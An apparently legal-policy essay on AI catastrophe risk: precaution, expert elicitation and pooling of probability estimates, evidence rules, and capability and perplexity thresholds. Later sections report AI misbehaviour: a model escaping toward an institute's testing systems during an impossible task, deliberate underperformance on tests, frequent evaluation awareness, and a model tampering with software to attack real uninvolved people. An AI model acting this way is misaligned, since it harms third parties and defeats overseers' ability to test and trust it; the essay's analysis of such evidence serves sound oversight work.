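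One reply is to restrict which outcomes count. Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that maximin is reasonable only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond the safe option, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic. The court in *Pfizer* similarly excluded conjecture, as did Germany's constitutional court when it rejected the complaint about the Large Hadron Collider.

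A filter of this kind excludes invented catastrophes, but it can still admit a threat with some scientific support and a minute probability. If officials then chose the measure by multiplying that probability by an enormous loss, the size of the loss would again dominate the decision. The evidence required should therefore depend on how restrictive the measure is, as with triggers and acceptance limits.

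Critics can answer that strong evidence of a catastrophe may arrive only with the catastrophe. Sunstein's idea of giving something up to keep options open partly addresses this problem. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator could therefore reasonably require less evidence to restrict publication of the weights than to stop all use of the model.

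### The sample case under *Pfizer*

The experts' account of how the model might help an attacker would satisfy Germany's constitutional court, and it would probably also give EU institutions enough evidence to act. A full assessment is impossible because there has been no laboratory trial and because the model's output tends to include remarks that it may be under test. Neither fact would by itself prove a danger.

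The five probabilities would matter less than the reasoning behind them. A 5% estimate with no explanation is still conjecture. If Expert E could point to data, officials should consider the estimate even though the other four experts disagree. Officials would also need advice from independent scientists, so a panel chosen by the company would not be enough. Following *Alpharma*, they might rely on laboratory trials of similar models, if the models were similar enough. A court might not extend the reasoning in *Pfizer*, which concerned the ordinary use of a product, to deliberate misuse.

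Several measures short of a ban would be proportionate, and each could have its own end point.

| Measure | When it would lapse |
|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices before general release | When independent scientists have reviewed the results |
| Detailed help with pathogens only for vetted biologists | When trials show that the model gives novices little practical help |
| No publication of the weights | When evidence shows that the model adds little to what attackers can already obtain |

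Officials could make the company responsible for the trial, since it stands to profit from the release. To be consistent, they would have to treat competing models with the same abilities in the same way. A ban on all use would be hard to defend if these measures could provide the protection the government had chosen.

Officials should also decide beforehand what result would end the restrictions. Expert C's estimate assumed that, of the groups that got past the safeguards, one in 20 would succeed in the laboratory because of the model's help. If 100 novices used the model in a trial and all of them failed, that would be strong evidence against a success rate that high, because a rate of one in 20 would produce no successes only about 0.6% of the time. But the result would barely distinguish a rate of 1 in 200 from 1 in 2,000, and real attackers might be more skilled or persistent than the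 volunteers. If officials insisted on ruling out even the lowest rate, the trial would need thousands of participants and the provisional restrictions could last indefinitely. If the trial instead showed that the model helped novices a great deal, officials could keep the restrictions based on that evidence rather than as a precaution.

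## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe as legal evidence

A government can take a precautionary measure without knowing the probability of harm, but a numerical limit, the Hand formula and the ALARP calculation all require one. Since there are no past AI catastrophes to count, the probability has to come from experts. An *elicited estimate* is a probability that analysts get by questioning experts under a set procedure. The details of the procedure affect how accurate the estimate is and how much a court should trust it.

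### How elicitation works

The analyst first has to write a question that every expert will read the same way. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by SaferAI, a French non-profit. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help, given the hardest security puzzle the model could solve. The experts wanted to know how well defended the target was, how long the group had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The group's later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray and colleagues, 2025), defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten.

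Experts often give four numbers instead of one: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. This reduces overconfidence. Many procedures also include calibration training. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Trainees are tested on questions whose answers are known, and most discover that their ranges are too narrow.

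In the *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the rest. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

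Near-consensus within one expert panel can mislead a judge, because another panel may agree on a different answer. SaferAI split its experts into two groups, gave them the same materials and let each group discuss them. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. The second thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that a model can help with the messier work of building malware. On the second-hardest puzzle, the first group's final answers were between 55% and 60%, while both answers from the second group were 33%.

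In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their tested accuracy. Besides the questions under study, each expert answers *seed questions*, whose answers only the analyst knows. For each, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the true answer should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The expert's *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much by chance. The *information score* is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off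 get no weight.

Cooke's method would appeal to a court because it weights experts by their performance on seed questions, which have known answers, rather than by their reputations. But the seed questions have to resemble the real one, and there is no set of questions about AI catastrophes with known answers. SaferAI gives its experts equal weight.

### The nuclear precedent

American regulators have relied on expert elicitation for decades. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), an assessment of five nuclear plants. Reviewers had criticised the expert judgements in a 1987 draft, so the NRC repeated the elicitation with formal training for the experts and a written record of their reasons, and averaged their answers with equal weights. The experts estimated parts of an accident, such as the pressure at which a containment building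 would fail, and engineers combined these estimates with equipment data in a probabilistic risk assessment. In most AI surveys, experts instead estimate the probability of the whole catastrophe.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encountered the problems of pooling expert estimates early, in studies of earthquake hazard. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used experts to estimate that hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States, and their results differed widely. In the Livermore study, one of the five experts on ground shaking dominated the average. A committee sponsored by the NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute concluded in 1997 that many of the pitfalls in such studies are procedural rather than technical. It recommended that experts question one another's models and then try to represent the range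 of informed opinion, including views they do not share.

The NRC's 1996 guidance on expert elicitation for nuclear waste suggests using elicitation when data are not reasonably obtainable. A regulator that applied this guidance to the sample case could refuse to accept estimates from the company's five experts in place of a laboratory trial the company could afford to run.

### What the AI surveys found

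Early surveys mostly asked for the chance of extinction or a similar outcome. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A 2022 forecasting tournament compared specialists with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the tournament's median estimates of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen as 1% among biological risk experts and 0.01% among superforecasters.

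*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries conducted between September and November 2025. For each of 24 types of risk, experts who knew the subject divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was over the next five years. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, their average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 types. For weapons and cyberattacks it was 21%, falling to 12% with "pragmatic" safeguards.

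A 21% risk spread evenly over five years is about 4.6% a year, which is close to Expert E's estimate, but the two figures describe different events. In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy, so a lawyer would be wrong to quote the result as a 21% chance of a million deaths. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, but they also argue that a 10% risk of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk frameworks.

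In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA brought it back down to 0.4%.

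The institute later surveyed 77 people, including 30 superforecasters, in connection with a laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* the same median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028, including accidental leaks. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that publishing only the median would have hidden.

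SaferAI has focused on cyberattacks. In its pilot, experts thought that AI models available at the time raised a criminal group's chance of creating malware from 25% to between 30% and 35%. Its larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025), built nine attack scenarios from the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success at each step and the damage. Nine of the 43 experts invited took part, and a single scenario required 50 estimates from each. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step, and the study's results are illustrative rather than forecasts.

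### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can yet check the predictions of catastrophe, but some of the same groups have made other predictions that researchers could check. In the trial behind the Parry survey, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus.

The forecasters had to predict what share of participants would complete all three core tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

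| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is better evidence about the forecasters than about current AI. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions, although the groups were small.

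Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI's performance on tests, which improved sooner than they expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. Most participants in the study by Williams and colleagues did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025. A court therefore can't correct expert estimates by assuming that they are always too high or always too low.

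Past accuracy is also weak evidence of who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. In the laboratory survey, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak estimate of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. Weighting experts by their accuracy, as Cooke proposed, would not have changed the result much.

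### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz had models play different experts in Delphi rounds. They tested the method on known quantities, such as how often an AI agent succeeds at a set of hacking tasks. The two leading models they used were off by an average of between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, accuracy fell sharply on two of the three task sets. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

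Barrett and colleagues compared simulated experts with their human panel on one ransomware scenario. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps compounded, the human estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times higher. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less danger from a more capable AI model, which made no sense under the terms of the question.

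A simulated panel has one advantage as evidence, which is that an opponent can rerun it with different assumptions. It is less useful as a source of independent opinion because five roles played by one model share its training and blind spots. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

### Pooling the five estimates

A regulator with several estimates often needs a single figure, and three common rules for getting one produce very different results in the sample case. The last two columns apply the Hand formula to a loss of $13.7 billion and the safeguard that halves the risk for $5 million a year.

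| Rule | Pooled yearly probability | As odds | Value of halving the risk | Safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.12% | 1 in 89 | $77 million | Yes |
| Median | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | $6.85 million | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.048% | 1 in 2,090 | $3.3 million | No |

The *arithmetic mean* adds the five estimates and divides by five. It is the right figure for calculating expected deaths if each expert is equally likely to be correct, and it keeps a serious warning from being lost. SaferAI's method similarly draws each simulated outcome from one randomly chosen expert. The drawback is that Expert E's estimate makes up 89% of the total, much as one expert dominated the Livermore earthquake study. Without Expert E, the mean would fall to 0.15%.

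The *median* is the middle estimate. No single extreme answer can move it far, so it is hard to manipulate. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was also considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But if Expert E found something the others had missed and raised their estimate from 5% to 50%, the median would still be 0.1%.

The *geometric mean* is the fifth root of the product of the five estimates. It suits experts who disagree by orders of magnitude, because it treats a tenfold difference the same way at any level. A closely related rule takes the geometric mean of the odds instead. Under that rule, if all the experts accept the same new evidence, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. The weakness of both rules is that one very low estimate can sharply lower the result. If Expert A said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, the geometric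 mean would fall to a quarter of its value, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

The model would fail the extended British limit of 1 in 100,000 a year under all three pooling rules, but it would fail a limit of 1 in 500 only under the arithmetic mean. A law that sets a limit inside the range of the estimates should therefore name the pooling rule before anyone knows which rule favours which side.

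### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

The chance of a mistake in the analysis can outweigh a tiny calculated risk, as it did with the extinction limits. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a general formula for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which covers both the case in which an expert's argument is sound and the case in which it is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

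Suppose there is a 1% chance that Expert A has made a serious mistake, and that the true risk would then be 1 in 1,000 a year. The result is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011, or about 1 in 91,000.

The corrected figure is 11 times Expert A's estimate, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction also moves the estimate from well below the extended British limit to just above it. The same correction would lower Expert E's estimate only from 5% to 4.95%.

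Mistakes of this size have happened. American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

The formula requires two more guesses, and a determined critic could choose them to make any activity look dangerous. It still helps in deciding how much weight to give a reassuring estimate. A claim that the risk is 1 in a million should rest on several independent arguments, so that one mistake would not undermine it. The physicists who defended the Large Hadron Collider eventually had such support, and Expert A would need it too.

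### Getting the numbers into court

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it, along with its known or potential error rate and the standards that control its use.

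Elicitation meets some of these factors fairly well, since the Delphi method has written procedures and a long record of use. But nobody knows its error rate for AI catastrophes, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found no consensus on the state of the art in modelling these risks. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. A judge might exclude Expert E's 5% on that ground if it was inferred directly from biology test scores. A judge would be more likely to admit the parts of an estimate that rest on measurements, such as how often testers got past the model's safeguards.

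Claimants could use Expert E's report as evidence that the company had received a warning, without proving that its 5% estimate was correct. To prove the actual size of the risk, they would need an expert who could defend the figure under cross-examination.

A judge can also exclude this kind of testimony because it has little to do with the dispute. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI concerned the company's move away from its non-profit origins. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge barred the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. According to ABC News, the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers. The ruling is little guide to what would happen in a case about those dangers.

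### Judicial review of an agency's estimate

Courts reviewing an agency's rule ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", not whether the agency's evidence satisfies *Daubert*. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they support its choice. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. It upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanent storage would release no significant radiation from nuclear waste, partly because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty.

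An agency could therefore probably rely on an expert panel for AI, but it would have to openly address the experts' disagreement. If it adopted the arithmetic mean in the sample case without mentioning that one expert's estimate accounted for most of it, a court could find that the agency had ignored an important part of the problem. The agency would be in a stronger position if it published every estimate with the expert's reasons, explained the pooling rule, and showed whether another rule would change the decision.

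### Probability of harm and standard of proof

As in the Benzene case, the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", applies to the size of the risk, not to whether the disaster will happen. If the law forbids a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000, the regulator has to prove that the risk probably exceeds that level.

If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, there is a 60% chance that the risk is above the limit, because Experts C, D and E say it is. The regulator would meet the civil standard, but not the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, which judges often put at around 75%. If the company had to prove that the risk was below the limit, only Expert A would support it, which gives a 20% chance. These percentages are crude, because five experts chosen by one company are not a fair sample of the possible values of the risk. But they show that the burden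 of proof can decide the case even when the estimates stay the same.

The legal test also helps determine how to pool expert estimates. Asking whether the risk is probably above a limit is close to asking whether the median estimate is above it. A test based on expected harm, like the Hand formula, requires the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean doesn't directly fit either test, though it may still be a reasonable best guess of the risk.

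### The incentive to commission low estimates

A company that needs a low estimate can influence it at every stage by choosing the experts, writing the question, selecting the background reading and picking the pooling rule. Replacing Expert E with someone who agrees with Expert A would cut the arithmetic mean from 1.12% to 0.12%, the median from 0.1% to 0.01% and the geometric mean from 0.048% to 0.0055%. Without anyone lying, this one replacement would make the risk look about a tenth as large under any of the three rules.

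Litigants can also be selective, because the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure usually let a party keep secret the opinions of experts it consulted but does not call as witnesses. A company could consult ten experts and present only the most reassuring, and claimants could likewise present only the most alarming. Simulated panels worsen the problem because a company can run hundreds in an afternoon and publish only one.

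A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the panel itself, fixing the question and pooling rule beforehand, and requiring companies to disclose every panel they commission. In court, Rule 706 lets a judge appoint an independent expert. Publishing each expert's estimate would also help, because readers could see how the pooled estimate changes when any one expert is left out.

### Legal uses that tolerate a wide spread

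Suppose credible estimates of the annual probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Even with this thousandfold spread, the estimates are enough to show that a company should have considered the risk. They also justify a trigger for further testing, because a mistaken trigger leads only to an unnecessary test. Nor does the spread matter if every estimate is on the same side of an acceptance limit, as is the case with the Dutch guide value.

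An acceptance limit between the lowest and highest expert estimates is much harder to defend, because the decision to allow or forbid the model would depend on which experts the regulator asked and how it combined their answers. Criminal penalties for exceeding such a limit would be even harder to justify, since a company could not know in advance whether it was breaking the law.

The spread in the estimates is the biggest problem for uses that need an exact amount of money. If the attack caused $13.7 billion in losses, the expected loss would be $137,000 a year on the lowest estimate and $137 million a year on the highest. An insurer setting a premium, or a jury calculating Weil's extra damages, could defend almost any figure in between.

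## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

Experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe, so AI companies mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do. For example, a model might cross a *capability threshold* when it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Anterola and colleagues report that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

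A *compute threshold* depends on the amount of computation used in training. For a standard language model, this is roughly six operations for every combination of a parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) and a token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

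Several AI laws set thresholds based on training compute, which a company can work out before training starts, so regulators can learn early which models to watch. But the amount of compute doesn't show whether a model has learned any dangerous biology. Caputo (2025) also pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were increasingly improving their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which takes computation after training that a training threshold does not count.

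Measures that come later are closer to the harm, but each still leaves something out.

| Measure | What it records | When it is available | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training | What the model can do |
| Pretraining loss | How well the model predicts text | During the main stage of training | Which abilities it has, and what later training adds |
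| Benchmark score | Correct answers on a fixed set of tasks | Once there is a model to test | Whether the model helps people do the real task |
| Uplift trial | How much better people do with the model than without it | Weeks or months later | Whether real attackers would do as well as volunteers |

### Three company frameworks

The next table paraphrases the main thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's thresholds are from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's are from September 2025, the same versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

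| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High" level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon (2025 wording) | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Cyber | None in the February 2026 policy | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
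| AI research | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher (2025 wording, since revised) | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate |

OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. Its "Critical" level requires safeguards during development. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent at the other two companies.

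Anthropic has rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) several times. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, while the July comparison used version 3.0 from February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's cyber category. The previous policy had described sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but Anthropic removed the category without having settled on a threshold or safeguards. It continued to test models for hacking ability, but the policy no longer required it to add safeguards based on the results. The August report lists five changes since the previous report, none of which is a new cyber threshold.

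Thresholds for AI research are less directly tied to any particular harm, because faster research could worsen many dangers. Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the past trend in AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks it. This is easier than forecasting deaths, but a company can also speed up by buying more chips, so a faster trend doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup.

Outsiders may also be unable to check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so even full publication might not have established how large the speedup was.

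### Wording based on harm and wording based on ability

OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm the model adds. A model can therefore cross one threshold without crossing the other.

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year by their chance of success and the damage each one does. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, then adjust for how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1. Access for vetted users counts as less than 1, and publishing the weights can count as more than 1.

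Suppose a model can automate attacks on well-defended networks, which puts it at OpenAI's High level, and public access would add $2 billion of harm a year. If the company offers it only to vetted security teams, and this cuts exposure to 2% of what public access would create, the added harm falls to $40 million. The model would then be below a regulator's harm-based threshold that defined "severe" as $1 billion, although its abilities would be the same.

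The opposite can also happen. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 ransomware attacks on hospitals a year, each success costs $10 million, and a model that writes persuasive emails raises the success rate from 5% to 6%. The added harm is:

10,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $1 billion a year.

This model might not meet OpenAI's wording, because it can't run an attack by itself or find flaws in software.

Harm-based wording is closer to the law's purpose, but it depends on disputed estimates of how many attackers there are and how often they succeed. Ability-based wording is easier to test and makes a better trigger for safeguards, though it will sometimes require them for a model that would have added little harm.

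### From a test score to an attack

A biology benchmark shows whether a model can answer questions correctly. To conclude that the model is dangerous, a regulator also has to assume that the answers would help people in a laboratory and that this help would lead to more successful attacks.

The first assumption has failed in one case. AI had matched top virologists on a written troubleshooting test, but novices using mid-2025 models did no better in the laboratory trial than novices using only the internet. A novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer, and laboratory work also takes manual skill.

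That result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, and 5 of the 76 without it. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. A 6-point rise would nearly double the number of novices who succeed. Researchers would need about 430 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%.

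A trial could also overstate or understate the danger because real attacks differ from trials. Volunteers get a working laboratory and have nothing to hide, while attackers must obtain materials and avoid the police. But attackers may have more skill, more time and a newer model.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A capability test can miss a dangerous model or flag a safe one. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and the test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. It catches eight dangerous models and misses two, but it also flags 18 safe ones, so most of the 26 flagged models are safe. A lower threshold might catch nine of the ten dangerous models but flag 36 safe ones.

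Eighteen false alarms may be tolerable if the test is only a trigger, but probably not if it is an acceptance limit. Missing a dangerous model is worst when the company publishes the weights.

When a model fails a test of dangerous ability, the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Users sometimes find better methods after release, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

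A high score is usually better evidence than a low one, since a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. But models can cheat, so testers need to check how a model got its score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, accidentally gave one model an impossible hacking task. AISI reports that the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts.

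Some companies have allowed for the fact that a negative test result is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards under its own precautionary trigger. It had not established that the model had crossed the biological threshold, but it could not rule this out.

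### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model behaves well, for instance when it could break a rule unnoticed. The figure does not cover tests of biological knowledge or hacking skill. It also does not mean that the model was sure it was being tested in those cases, or that it behaved differently as a result.

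Awareness of being tested affects the two kinds of test differently. An exam can measure a student's mathematics even though the student knows it is an exam, but it is a poor way to find out whether the student cheats when nobody is watching. The 96% figure is a strong reason to doubt that good behaviour in such tests predicts good behaviour in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that the model was hiding dangerous skills. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, or be aware of evaluations more often, than it believed.

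*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they relied on. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

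### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a more general measure of ability. Companies train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the training rewards good results. *Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before:

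L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

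Pachocki also published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it because it leaves out reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall ability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite having a lower loss than o3, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*,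 2026), so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan's objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 could have allowed most of the progress between the two models.

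Kaplan also argued that companies could game the measure by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any test text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

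Honest companies could also get different results. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference.

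Kaplan's last objection was that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

These are good objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. Larsen and colleagues consider even a limit on loss alone worth adopting if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could improve the standard later. A law about catastrophes faces a greater difficulty, which is that nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be. A sudden fall in loss is therefore a good reason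 to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it can't show whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

### The sample case

The written tests show that the model in the sample case knows a good deal of biology, but not whether it would help a novice in the laboratory, so they can't establish whether it crosses OpenAI's biological threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold would be even harder to apply, because it also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm they would do.

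The model commented on being tested, so any refusals of dangerous requests during evaluations are weaker evidence of how it would behave outside them. Its good biology scores are still evidence of its ability, provided it did not cheat or memorise the answers.

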